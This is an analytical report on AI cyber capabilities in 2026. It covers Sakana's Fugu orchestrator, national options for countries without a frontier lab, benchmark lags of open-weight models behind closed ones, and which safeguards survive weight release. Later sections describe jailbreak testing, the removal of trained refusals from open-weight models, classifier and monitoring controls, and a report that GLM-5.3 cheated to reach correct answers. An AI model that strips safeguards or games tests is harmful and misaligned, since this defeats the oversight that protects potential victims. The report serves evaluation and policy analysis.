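Sakana published its first cyber scores in July, when it released a specialised version, Fugu-Cyber. Sakana AI's *Introducing Fugu-Cyber* reports scores of 86.9% on CyberGym and 72.1% on CTI-REALM, which the company calls comparable to GPT-5.5-Cyber and Mythos Preview. In CyberGym, a different test from CyberBinGym, an agent gets a program's source code and a description of a known flaw, and has to produce an input that triggers it. In CTI-REALM, an agent has to use written reports about attackers to write rules that detect an attack.

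These skills are useful to defenders, but neither test requires a model to take control of a program or move through a network. CyberBinGym showed that a model's score for finding flaws is a poor guide to how well it can exploit them. Both of Fugu-Cyber's scores come from Sakana, and no independent tester appears to have confirmed them. At most, they support the claim that Fugu-Cyber was close to the spring's best American models at reproducing known flaws and writing detection rules. Sakana's product page still showed the July scores in late November, after OpenAI had released GPT-6 Cyber and Anthropic had released Mythos 5.2.

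Despite such scores, Sakana warns that a model used on its own will produce false alarms, and that specialised agents and people need to confirm a flaw before anyone proposes a patch. It reviews every application for Fugu-Cyber by hand and prohibits offensive misuse.

### What happens if a supplier withdraws?

Sakana launched Fugu ten days after the US government's order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and advertised it as "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". The company says Fugu sends work to other suppliers if one restricts access.

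This should keep the service running, but the answers may get worse. If Anthropic had withdrawn Opus 4.8 from the June pool, Ultra would have had to give the first step of the cipher task to GPT or Gemini. On software repairs, the better of those two scored 58.6, compared with 69.2 for Opus. Sakana hasn't published a score for Ultra without Opus, which would be the best measure of the effect of losing it.

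Customers of the basic Fugu can exclude a supplier themselves, and Sakana says this doesn't require retraining. Adding a model is probably harder, because Fugu first has to learn what the new model is good at.

If Washington restricted every American model above a certain level of ability, Fugu could lose all three named models at once. The Decoder made this point at the launch and concluded that an orchestrator may be more resilient than a single model but doesn't provide true sovereignty.

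Fugu also depends on its suppliers for progress. Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu*, which announced a test version in April, reported SWE-Bench Pro scores of 54.2 for Ultra and 53.4 for Opus 4.6, the best single model in the comparison. Two months later, Ultra's score had risen by 19.5 points, but the best score among available single models had also risen by nearly 16. The advantage from orchestration grew from 0.8 to 4.5 points. However, when Sakana had agents improve the training of a small language model, Ultra's average lead over the best single model was smaller than the variation between its own runs.

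If a Chinese developer stopped publishing weights, Sakana would face less disruption because it could keep running the copies it had, though they would gradually fall behind newer models. If Sakana only rented the model through the developer's own service, it would be as exposed as it is with an American supplier.

Sakana AI has since moved towards open models, adding Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron models to the pool. Its product page, *Sakana Fugu multi-agent system as a model*, now says that Ultra "does not rely on individual proprietary frontier models" and coordinates open and specialised ones. This could mean that the pool contains no closed models, or only that Ultra could work without any particular one. The page rules out Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra by name but doesn't give a full list. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so a pool with fewer closed American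 models may well depend more on China.

For customers outside Japan, Fugu is another foreign service that its owner can withdraw. Sakana doesn't yet offer it in the European Union because of data protection and other European rules.

American suppliers see only the steps that Fugu sends to their models, so they may find it hard to tell what the whole job is for. Much of the responsibility for stopping misuse then falls on Sakana, which knows the customer and sees the complete request.

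### Namazu and Sawara

Sakana's Namazu models are foreign open-weight models with extra training for Japan. Sakana AI (2026) explains that this kind of training can make a model lose knowledge it gained in earlier training. The company says its method preserves the original model's general knowledge and its skill in mathematics and programming, while improving its Japanese, its grasp of Japanese culture and business, and the neutrality of its answers.

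Adapting an existing model, as was done with Namazu, is a cheap way to get a capable model that works well in Japanese. It doesn't give Japan a stronger cyber model, because Namazu keeps the original's programming ability and so is about as good at security as the original.

Aillis, a Japanese medical AI company, uses Namazu in a search tool for doctors. A test version of the tool scored 96.4% on the February 2026 medical licensing examination. Aillis described this as the best published result among domestic foundation models recognised by an industry ministry programme. "Domestic" here can include a model originally trained abroad.

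Sakana is also preparing to run models entirely inside Japan. With the weights on local servers, a hospital or ministry wouldn't have to send its data abroad, and no foreign developer could cut off its access. It would still need chips, and it would still depend on someone publishing a better model to adapt next year.

Sakana is training its own model, Sawara, to reduce that last dependence. No one has tested it on security work, so we can't yet say whether it could replace Opus or GPT in Fugu's pool.

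### Sakana's security and defence work

Sakana AI (2026) announced a Security Research Group on 20 November. The group is separate from the commercial business and plans to publish research, tests and practical guidelines. Its premise is that AI finds flaws faster than organisations can fix them, the same problem that slowed Project Glasswing.

The group proposes preventing more flaws during design. In the web shop, for instance, the developers could build every page on a component that refuses access by default, so a programmer couldn't forget the permission check on the invoice page. Sakana notes that the FBI listed this type of flaw among those that attackers exploited with AI agents. The group also wants to find ways to check automated repairs against criteria that the repairing software can't rewrite, and to let defensive agents in different organisations learn from each other's observations.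 It has only just started, so these are still plans.

The announcement also explains why a better model wouldn't be enough for many Japanese organisations. They often pay outside vendors to maintain their systems, and the contract may not make clear who has to install a patch. Some have old systems and incomplete records of their software, so they can't easily tell whether a new flaw affects them. The organisations also can't quickly hire many more IT staff. Sakana sells consulting and software for these problems, but it bases its description on public documents, including a request from Japan's financial regulator and central bank.

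Sakana set up a defence subsidiary a week later. Jiji Press reported in *Japan's Sakana AI Sets Up Defense-Related Unit* (2026) that Sakana Defense hopes to win Defence Ministry orders for drone AI and for command and control, the systems commanders use to follow events and direct their forces. The parent company wanted a separate firm so it could manage highly classified information more strictly.

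The ministry plans to use Japanese-developed AI for command and control, and a Sakana model is among the candidates. The choice depends largely on what the ministry counts as Japanese. The June version of Fugu would be hard to use with secrets because it sends parts of each task to American companies. A Namazu model on a military server would keep the data in Japan, but it would still be built on a foreign model. Sawara could meet a stricter definition if it is good enough.

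Sakana's funding is also partly foreign. eWeek's *Sakana AI Becomes Japan's Most Valuable Unicorn* lists the Japanese bank MUFG among its investors, alongside several American funds and In-Q-Tel, which invests for US intelligence agencies. As with Z.ai's state investors, the foreign investment doesn't prove outside control, but it is another reason to be careful about calling Sakana's technology independent.

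### Tokyo's cyber policy

The Japanese government began negotiating for access to Mythos in May. What the talks achieved is hard to judge because Glasswing's newer members are unnamed. Any Japanese organisation that got access to Mythos 5 would have lost it under the June order, which made no exception for close American allies.

Japan's government treats the growing number of flaws discovered by AI as a national security issue. According to Sakana, the government is asking software vendors, as part of a government-wide package, to build in security from the start and use advanced AI throughout development. Financial regulators have told institutions to involve their top management directly. These measures are useful whichever country's models companies use, and they address the lack of staff and clear responsibilities, which a new model would not fix.

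Since 1 October, Japan's police and Self-Defense Forces have been able to enter and disable servers used in serious cyberattacks, under an active cyber defence law that parliament passed in 2025. They normally need approval from an independent commission first. That requirement probably limits how much of an operation they can leave to an AI agent, which might otherwise find a server and attack it within minutes.

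To disable a server, officials need a way into it, which may mean finding a vulnerability and writing an exploit. A hosted American model is awkward for this work because Fable refuses to write exploits, and the supplier of a less restricted model could see what Japan was planning to attack. Officials could avoid this by running an open-weight model themselves, but it would be much worse at writing exploits. Secret offensive work is therefore the strongest argument for a capable Japanese model, although it's a much narrower need than protecting hospitals and banks.

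### Options for countries without a frontier laboratory

Most governments face a similar choice to Japan's, often with less money and fewer engineers.

| Option | Cost | Dependence | Cyber capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy access to a closed model | Pay by use; Fable 5 launched at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens | The supplier or its government can end access | The best available, within limits set by the supplier |
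| Adapt an open-weight model | Specialists and hardware, such as an eight-chip server for GLM-5.2 | Needs chips and future releases, but existing copies keep working | Some months behind, and much weaker at exploitation so far |
| Coordinate several models | Fugu Ultra starts at $5 and $30; building an orchestrator also takes research staff | Less exposed to one supplier, but still exposed to a wide restriction | Sometimes better than any model in the pool; unproven on attacks |
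| Train a model | By far the highest, and it recurs with each generation | Independent of foreign weights, but usually still needs foreign chips | Uncertain until someone tests the result |

Mistral AI in Paris is the best-known European company trying to train competitive models. It raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, in a round led by the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML. That December it released Mistral Large 3, an open-weight model with 675 billion parameters, trained on about 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips. European organisations can keep and adapt the model whatever the American or Chinese government decides, and Europe retains people who know how to build the next one. But Mistral still needed American chips, and a general model of this size isn't necessarily good at cyber work. A government would have to test how well it finds and exploits flaws before relying on it in place of Mythos.

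Training a national model mainly to defend ordinary software seems like poor value for most countries. They could buy access to the best closed model and spend much of the savings on people who can confirm and repair flaws. They should also keep an open-weight model running on their own hardware for sensitive work and in case a supplier withdraws. Orchestration can make it easier to switch between the two models, but countries still need to test the local model on their own systems before an emergency to find out whether it can do the job.

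## How far do open-weight models trail the closed ones on cyber tasks?

Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four to seven months on cyber tasks, according to most estimates testers published between July and December 2026. That figure averages over very different skills. Open-weight models nearly match the closed ones at finding flaws and solving short puzzles, but are much worse at turning a flaw into a working exploit and at keeping a long attack going.

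### Turning scores into months

To measure the lag, testers give an open-weight model and a series of closed models the same tasks, find the closed model with the closest score, and count the months between the two releases. Suppose the best closed model scored 30% in November, 40% in February and 60% in April, and an open-weight model released in June scores 41%. The February model has the closest score, so the lag is four months. The April model's 19-point lead doesn't affect the result.

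The lag therefore measures how long open developers took to reach a level that closed ones had already passed. They may need more or less time to reach the current best. AISI warns that its July estimate can't be used to predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

The same lag also leaves open-weight models further behind in capability when closed models are improving quickly. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* estimates the longest task, measured by a human expert's working time, that a model can complete at least half the time. According to the newsletter *Import AI 452*, the study drew on seven benchmarks and built a new set of 291 tasks, with time estimates that ten offensive security professionals calibrated. GPT-5.3 Codex and Opus 4.6 reached just over three hours.

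The length of the cyber tasks that models can manage has doubled every 5.7 months for models released since 2024. GLM-5, the predecessor of GLM-5.2, also had a lag of 5.7 months, or one doubling, so it could manage tasks about half as long as the best closed model could. If the lag is L months and the doubling time is D months, the open-weight model can manage 2^(−L/D) of the length that the best closed model can. The same lag therefore means a larger difference in ability when the doubling time is shorter. With a six-month lag, the open-weight model can manage 59% of the length when the doubling time is eight months and 35% when it is four.

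### AISI's puzzles and its simulated company

AISI's July study used 70 narrow tasks, each testing a particular skill, such as exploiting a website, breaking a cipher or working out what a compiled program does. Eighteen suit a technical person with little security experience, 25 suit someone with one to three years in the field, and 19 suit someone with three to ten. The other eight need an expert with more than ten years. Each model had five attempts at every task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

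GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which had come out five months earlier. GLM-5.2 performed similarly to its two closed counterparts at all four difficulty levels, so it wasn't making up for failures on hard tasks by doing well on easy ones. There were only eight expert tasks, though, so the comparison at that level is rough.

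AISI also tested the models on "The Last Ones", the 32-step cyber range from the first section, which simulates an attack on a company's network. Each model starts with access to the network and has to exploit a planned chain of flaws across four subnets. AISI ran each model ten times, with up to 100 million tokens per run.

GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released a little under seven months earlier. It kept pace with the newer Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been the best closed model at cyber work even when it came out.

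AISI's headline lag of four to seven months combines two results for GLM-5.2, four months on the narrow tasks and nearly seven on the range, so the spread isn't a margin of error. The headline figure leaves out V4 Pro's result on the range, a lag of more than seven months.

In AISI's internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025, the lag was six to ten months. The evidence that it has since shrunk comes mainly from the narrow tasks, because GLM-5.2's result on the range is consistent with the earlier lag. AISI gives the ranges less weight because it has fewer of them. AISI also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the skill for the next step or because it loses track of a long task.

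Open-weight models were much cheaper at the developers' advertised prices.

| What AISI priced | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| One range run of 100 million tokens | $85 (Opus 4.5 or 4.6) | $46 (GLM-5.2), $1.19 (DeepSeek V4 Pro) |
| One narrow task that both models always solved | $15.17 (Opus 4.6) | $6.12 (GLM-5.2) |
| One narrow task that both models always solved | $12.50 (Opus 4.5) | $0.28 (DeepSeek V4 Pro) |

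The cost figures for single tasks are the fairer comparison because both models completed the tasks. On the range, the attack that cost $1.19 didn't get as far. AISI ran the open-weight models through other hosting companies, so its actual costs may have differed.

### CAISI's scores and what 400 points mean

CAISI reached a similar result in July using different tests, on which GLM-5.2 performed on par with Opus 4.6 from February, again a lag of about four months.

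One of its tests, ExploitBench, uses 41 real vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each one, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, then tries to build the most powerful exploit it can. The score is the share of 16 achievements the model completes, from reaching the faulty code to running the attacker's own code, so a model can score 21.4% without completing a fifth of the exploits. The other test, CTF-Archive, consists of difficult capture-the-flag puzzles, and its score is the share solved.

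| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | No score | 32% (estimated from a subset) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |

CAISI combines such results on a scale that uses the same convention as chess ratings. A lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a model that solves half its tasks has odds of 1. A model 400 points stronger has odds of 10, which is a 91% chance of success.

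The scale comes from a statistical method designed for human exams. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and sets the chance of success at 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)). The odds of success are e^(θ−δ), so when two models attempt the same task, the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference between their abilities.

On CTF-Archive, for example, GLM-5.2 scored 39.3%, or odds of 0.65, and Mythos Preview scored 65.6%, or odds of 1.91. The ratio of these odds is about 2.9, and 400 times its base-10 logarithm gives a gap of roughly 190 points. CAISI estimates the gap differently, using results from several tests and a separate difficulty for each task.

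The same calculation for ExploitBench gives about 280 points, though this figure is rougher because the benchmark's score counts partial achievements. It still shows a limitation of the scale, which assumes that one model's advantage over another is the same on every task. If GLM-5.2 is further behind at exploitation than at puzzles, a single cyber rating does not show the difference.

### Why "matches Mythos" was only partly true

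GLM-5.2 scored higher than the best Claude Code run in one of Semgrep's tests for missing permission checks, the flaw in the web-shop example. Its F1 score was 39% with a plain prompt, compared with 37% for Claude Code. F1 combines the share of real flaws that a model finds (r) with the share of its reports that are correct (p), as 2pr/(p + r). In Semgrep's separate August test, for instance, Opus 5 found 38.2% of the flaws and about three quarters of its reports were correct, for an F1 of about 51%.

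GLM-5.2's two-point lead shows that an open-weight model could compete with an expensive closed one at noticing this kind of flaw. It doesn't show that GLM-5.2 was better than Claude, especially since the two used different harnesses. Kimi K2.7 had also found the same flaws as Fable 5 when Anthropic repeated Amazon's tasks in June, so a Chinese model matched a Mythos-class one on some detection tasks.

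But those flaws were easy, and we can't rank models by a task they all pass. Graphistry's praise for GLM-5.2 doesn't show how close it is to Mythos either, because a model can be worth recommending for everyday security work and still be far behind Mythos at hard exploits.

The gap is clear on ExploitBench, where the most valuable achievement is arbitrary code execution (making the target run whatever the attacker wants). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that neither GLM-5.2 nor Kimi K3 achieved this on any of the 41 vulnerabilities. In the joint assessment of K3 by UK AISI / CAISI (2026), the most capable American models achieved it on an average of 20.

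ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed* gives overall scores of 32% for K3, 24% for GLM-5.2 and 76.2% on average for the top American models. CAISI had given GLM-5.2 21.4% two weeks earlier, so a difference of two or three points between reports shouldn't count as progress. K3's eight-point lead over GLM-5.2 is large enough to take seriously. But K3 scored lower than GPT-5.5, which was released in April and got 40.7% in CAISI's earlier report, so K3 was probably more than three months behind on this test.

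An earlier model showed the same pattern. Lawfare describes an independent evaluation of Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot released in late January. K2.5 was competitive with Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 on structured security tasks, even though those models were only one or two months older. It was weaker at discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities.

The Decoder suggested that distillation, or training on another model's answers, might explain K3's weakness. The public versions of the strongest closed models refuse most requests for exploits, so a developer using their answers would get few exploits to train on. This explanation fits the results, but the scores don't show how Moonshot trained K3, and exploitation may be harder to learn.

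### Kimi K3 on longer attacks

K3 did better on The Last Ones. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 also completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the first model to do so was Mythos Preview, in a result AISI published in April. K3, an open-weight model, did it about three months later.

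The short lag between first successes doesn't show that K3 is as capable as the closed models. The strongest closed models completed the range in six and seven of their ten attempts, while K3's single success is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to over 40%. UK AISI / CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. The range has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers deliberately included a route through it. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* says the completed run doesn't show how reliably K3 could attack real companies.

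Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, also found mixed results. It ran K3 on three sets of tasks: Atomic Tasks, CyScenarioBench and FrontierCyber. Atomic Tasks are limited technical problems, and K3 solved several, including attacking browsers and forging certificates. CyScenarioBench tests whether a model can plan a multi-stage attack and recover when something fails. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that K3 was the first open-weight model to solve any of its challenges. GLM-5.2 had often completed the early stages but never a whole challenge.

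No publicly evaluated model had scored above zero on CyScenarioBench by the end of 2025. Closed models first solved parts of it in early 2026, and K3 had its first success roughly half a year later. However, the closed models had moved well beyond a first success. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives average success rates of 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 59% for GPT-6 Astra.

FrontierCyber asks for new vulnerabilities in real software and hardware. K3 made some progress but solved nothing.

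| FrontierCyber difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Irregular thinks the remaining gap comes more from unreliability over long tasks than from a lack of security knowledge. K3 could adapt known exploit techniques and build its own tools, but it was not consistent enough to carry vulnerability research through to a proven result on a complex system.

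### Has GLM-5.3 reached the April level?

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. Neither AISI nor CAISI appears to have published scores for it, so the best evidence comes from Epoch AI. GLM-5.3 was the strongest open-weight model on Epoch's Cyber ECI, an index of cyber capability, and Barry placed it six to seven months behind the leading closed models.

Epoch also tested it on a practical attack, using patches that hadn't reached users yet. The corrected code for open-source software is often public before the update goes out, so an attacker can study it and target people who still have the old version.

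*Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 produced working exploits for six releases of Firefox at roughly $1,000 each. Without human help, the model built web pages that could read files on a visitor's computer and send them to the attacker. The experiments took place offline, in a sandbox.

This is a more serious result than GLM-5.2 or K3 had produced on ExploitBench. It also shows that an open-weight model could write exploits by November, though in July it was reasonable to say that none could. But GLM-5.3 could see from the published fixes where to look, so the experiment doesn't show that it could have found the flaws itself. GLM-5.3 also failed to repeat the attack on Chrome. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, say that better prompting or a stronger model might change that.

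Lambert argued in October that GLM-5.3 had passed the level of Mythos Preview "by all measures". By Epoch's index, he could be right only if Barry counted back from the article's publication in November, which would match GLM-5.3 with the best closed model of April or May. Barry more likely counted back from GLM-5.3's release in August, since lags are usually measured from release to release. That would match it with the best closed model of January or February, before Mythos Preview.

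Lambert also acknowledges that he isn't a cyber expert. Testing GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench and The Last Ones would provide much better evidence, since Mythos Preview has already attempted both. If GLM-5.3 has caught up, it should be able to exploit some of the V8 flaws to run its own code, and it should complete The Last Ones more often than K3 did.

### Do the tests underestimate open-weight models?

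Some users of Chinese models think the official tests are unfair to those models. They argue that a model that writes a lot before acting will reach the token limit early, and that it won't perform at its best in a generic harness.

A score at a fixed token limit can reflect the limit as much as the model's ability. In the time-horizon study, GPT-5.3 Codex initially managed tasks of 3.1 hours, but the figure rose to 10.5 hours when the model could retry its failures with ten million tokens. AISI accepts that its tests probably underestimate open-weight models slightly, because it didn't try to tune the set-up for them.

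Harnesses matter too, as Semgrep's 6.5-fold difference showed. CAISI used a standard agent that lets a model reason, use a tool, read the result and continue. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) argues that testing models in isolation "materially understates the risk", because attackers use models with tools and a harness. The argument is sound, though Booz Allen is a consultancy that sells security services.

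GPT-5.3 Codex is a closed model, so its improvement shows that closed models also benefit from larger budgets. The lag therefore isn't necessarily much shorter than testers report. AISI repeated its narrow-task comparison with its full set of 96 tasks and 50 million tokens per task, 20 times the original limit. The open-weight models still matched the same closed models as before.

K3 failed to exploit anything in CyberBinGym even in Moonshot's own harness, which is also evidence that the harness isn't to blame. For GLM-5.2, CAISI used Z.ai's recommended settings and reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to make sure the compressed weights worked properly.

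The objection is strongest for the range results. GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model, but something went wrong after step 11. A harness that kept good notes and gave each new step a fresh start might help a lot if the model was losing track of what it had already learned, but not if it didn't know how to carry out the next step. AISI's results don't show which was the problem.

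Price also complicates the comparison, because testers usually give each model the same number of tokens, while an attacker is more likely to have a fixed amount of money. One range run with Opus cost $85, which would buy about 70 runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Extra attempts help if the model sometimes succeeds, but not if it always stalls at the same step. If K3 completed the range in one attempt out of ten and the attempts were independent, ten attempts would give a 65% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9^10), about the same as one attempt with the best closed models. On a real network, though, the failed attempts might well alert the defenders.

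The tests can also overstate what open-weight models can do. ExploitBench and CTF-Archive are public, so a model may have been trained on similar material or even the solutions. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on CAISI's cyber tests but was clearly weaker on CAISI's private software test. This doesn't prove that GLM-5.2's cyber scores were inflated, because closed models can benefit from public tests too, but it is a reason not to assume that every error understates open-weight models' abilities.

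The testers switched off the closed models' classifiers to measure their full ability, so the lag reflects what the models can do rather than what the public can get from them. An open-weight model may already be the most useful one available to someone whom OpenAI or Anthropic would refuse.

The objection probably justifies lowering AISI's range estimate slightly, but nobody has shown by how many months. To find out, testers would need to run each model in its best available harness at several budgets and compare success at equal cost.

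### The latest estimates

The newest official figure, from December, is a lag of four to six months. Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), wrote that AISI's reporting suggests this lag, according to Help Net Security. In the quoted passage, he doesn't say which open-weight models the figure covers.

| Source | Open-weight model | Basis | Lag |
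|---|---|---|---|
| *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* | GLM-5 | Length of task | 5.7 months |
| AISI, July | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Narrow tasks | 5 months |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Narrow tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Cyber ranges | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Several cyber tests combined | About 4 months |
| Barry, November | GLM-5.3 | Cyber ECI | 6 to 7 months |
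| NCSC, citing AISI, December | Not named | AISI's reporting | 4 to 6 months |

These figures don't show a clear trend over 2026. Barry's figure is higher than AISI's narrow-task result, but it is for a later model and uses a different index. We would need the same test on successive open-weight models to know whether the lag was growing. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a vaguer finding from the nonprofit SaferAI that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks.

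The testers also disagree about whether cyber work is a relative strength of open-weight models. CAISI matched GLM-5.2's overall ability to that of GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months, which is longer than GLM-5.2's cyber lag. In May it had put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind overall, according to Signal and Syntax's *NIST says DeepSeek V4 Pro trails the frontier by about eight months* (2026). Epoch AI finds the opposite, an average general lag of four months since January 2026 and a longer one for cyber. The mix of tasks in each index could easily produce this disagreement, because an index with many exploitation tasks will make open-weight models look further behind than one made up mostly of puzzles.

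A lag measured at release also becomes out of date as soon as the closed developers release something new. GLM-5.3 was four to seven months behind when it was released in August, which put it level with closed models from between January and April. Unless a stronger open-weight model has appeared since, people who rely on open weights in early December have capabilities that closed models had eight to eleven months ago. Moonshot and Tencent have released newer models, but with reduced offensive skills.

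The closed models made large gains in those months. Zero Energy, the hardened AISI range that the two Astra models solved, is much harder than The Last Ones. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps and gave it three separate groups of Windows systems, for offices, network management and research. The models started without passwords and had to recover the one that controls the research systems, in the scrambled form Windows stores. Solving the range took GPT-6 Astra a median of 42.6 hours and $429, more than twice what the newer GPT-6.2 Astra needed.

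GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. It is newer than the closed models that GLM-5.3 probably matches, so GLM-5.3 would very likely fail too, though no one appears to have tested it.

Haigh expects open-weight models to reach Astra's cyber level during 2027. OpenAI released Astra in September, so a lag of four to seven months would mean they reach it between January and April. This assumes that open developers can repeat the step from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra as quickly as they repeated earlier ones. The evidence on exploitation suggests they may need longer, and the second half of 2027 would still fit Haigh's forecast.

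## What control is lost when a cyber-capable model's weights are published?

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer see who uses the model, stop them or take the model back. Every copy starts with the refusals the developer trained into it, but anyone who has a copy can remove them. Companies that host the model can choose to control how their customers use it. Anyone who runs the model on their own machine decides which controls, if any, to keep.

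### Which controls survive

| Control | Developer's own service | Another hosting company | Private copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Works | Works, unless the host offers an altered version | Works until the holder removes it |
| Classifiers | Developer runs them | Only if the host adds some | Only if the holder adds some |
| Monitoring | Developer sees all use | Only if the host does it | Ends |
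| Identity checks | Developer sets them | Only if the host asks | Ends |
| Bans | Developer closes the account | Host closes the account, but the customer can go elsewhere | Ends |
| Patches to safeguards | Reach every user at once | When the host installs them | Only if the holder installs them |
| Withdrawal | Developer switches the model off | Host can stop offering it | Ends |

If the thief from the web-shop example asks a closed model to help him collect other people's invoices, the model may refuse. If he words the request more innocently, a classifier may still block it, and monitoring may show that he is trying invoice numbers in sequence at dozens of shops. The developer can then close his account, and identity checks make it harder for him to open another. If he runs GLM-5.2 on his own server instead, the model's refusals are the only safeguard left. AISI describes the loss of the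 others as permanent.

Closed models can be jailbroken too. FAR.AI, a nonprofit, found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in tests of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web. But the developer of a closed model can fix a weakness for every user at once, as Anthropic did when it trained a new classifier for Fable in June. Z.ai can publish a better-protected version of GLM-5.2, but the old files will still work, and criminals have no reason to replace them.

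Closed and open-weight models differ most in whether the developer can withdraw them. Anthropic switched Fable off worldwide on the evening it received the government's order. If Z.ai deleted GLM-5.2 from its public pages, people could still copy it from one another, which the MIT licence allows.

Hosts matter because few people own a server that can run these models. A company that serves GLM-5.2 to customers handles their requests, so it can screen and record them. A cloud company that only rents out the server usually doesn't look at what its customer asks the model. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* points out that running Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 at a workable level takes enormous computing power, which must discourage many amateurs.

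Smaller models lower that barrier. Z.ai has also published GLM-5.3 Flash, which has 320 billion parameters, less than half as many as GLM-5.2, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave Flash public information about two known flaws, one of them in Chrome. The model combined them into a working exploit in eight hours, at a cost of $20.40 and with 20 minutes of a researcher's attention.

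### Why two tests of GLM-5.2's refusals disagreed

In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 openly malicious requests but none of the ten exploit-building tasks. In tests by the nonprofit SaferAI, it refused none of the offensive tasks. The requests were very different, so these results don't necessarily conflict.

CAISI wrote each of the 30 requests as a single message with a clearly stated malicious or unauthorised purpose, because so much security work is legitimate that a request without a stated purpose is hard to judge. The messages asked for help such as attack ideas, sabotage and ways around common defences. CAISI also tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks and used the one that worked best on the model. GLM-5.2 still refused most requests, and the jailbreak often made its answers less detailed.

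The ten exploit-building tasks came from ExploitBench, so they were technical and mentioned no victim. SaferAI's tasks also came from a cyber benchmark, and such tasks normally set a technical goal without stating a criminal purpose. If SaferAI's tasks fit that pattern, both organisations found that GLM-5.2's responses depend on what users say they intend and very little on how dangerous the work is.

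CAISI's tests don't quite prove this, because the two sets of requests differed in format as well as stated purpose. The malicious requests were single messages, while the exploit-building tasks were long jobs with tools, and a model may refuse less once it is well into the work. Giving GLM-5.2 the same ten tasks with a criminal purpose stated at the start would separate the two explanations.

The distinction hardly matters to an attacker, who doesn't have to tell the model about the crime. GLM-5.3, released in August, behaves in much the same way. In Anthropic's tests, it refused harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's own models did, Tom's Hardware reports. Yet it refused nothing when the security-testing company Irregular ran the officially released version through 13 multi-stage attack scenarios, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to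 correct answers* (2026). DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused AISI's narrow tasks, mainly those that involved working out what a compiled program does, but the refusals barely hindered the testers.

### What happens when someone removes the refusals

All these results are for models with their trained refusals intact, but someone who has the weights can change the model itself. CAISI tested only what users could get by changing their prompts, so it calls its findings a lower bound on how easy misuse is.

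Anthropic did this to GLM-5.3, and the altered model refused only 6% of harmful requests. The altered Flash refused 14%. Kumari reports that GLM-5.3 could still do most of its normal work afterwards, so an attacker would lose little capability by making the change. Most attackers wouldn't need to alter a model themselves. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* found thousands of versions of advanced open-weight models on Hugging Face whose safeguards someone had deliberately removed. Tom's Hardware says the people who make these versions mainly intend them for simulated attacks, a legitimate use, but anyone can download them.

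*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) measured how much more dangerous models become when their safeguards are removed, testing cyber skills among others. The increase was greater for larger models. This makes sense, because a small model can't write a difficult exploit even if it never refuses, so its refusals hold back less than a larger model's do.

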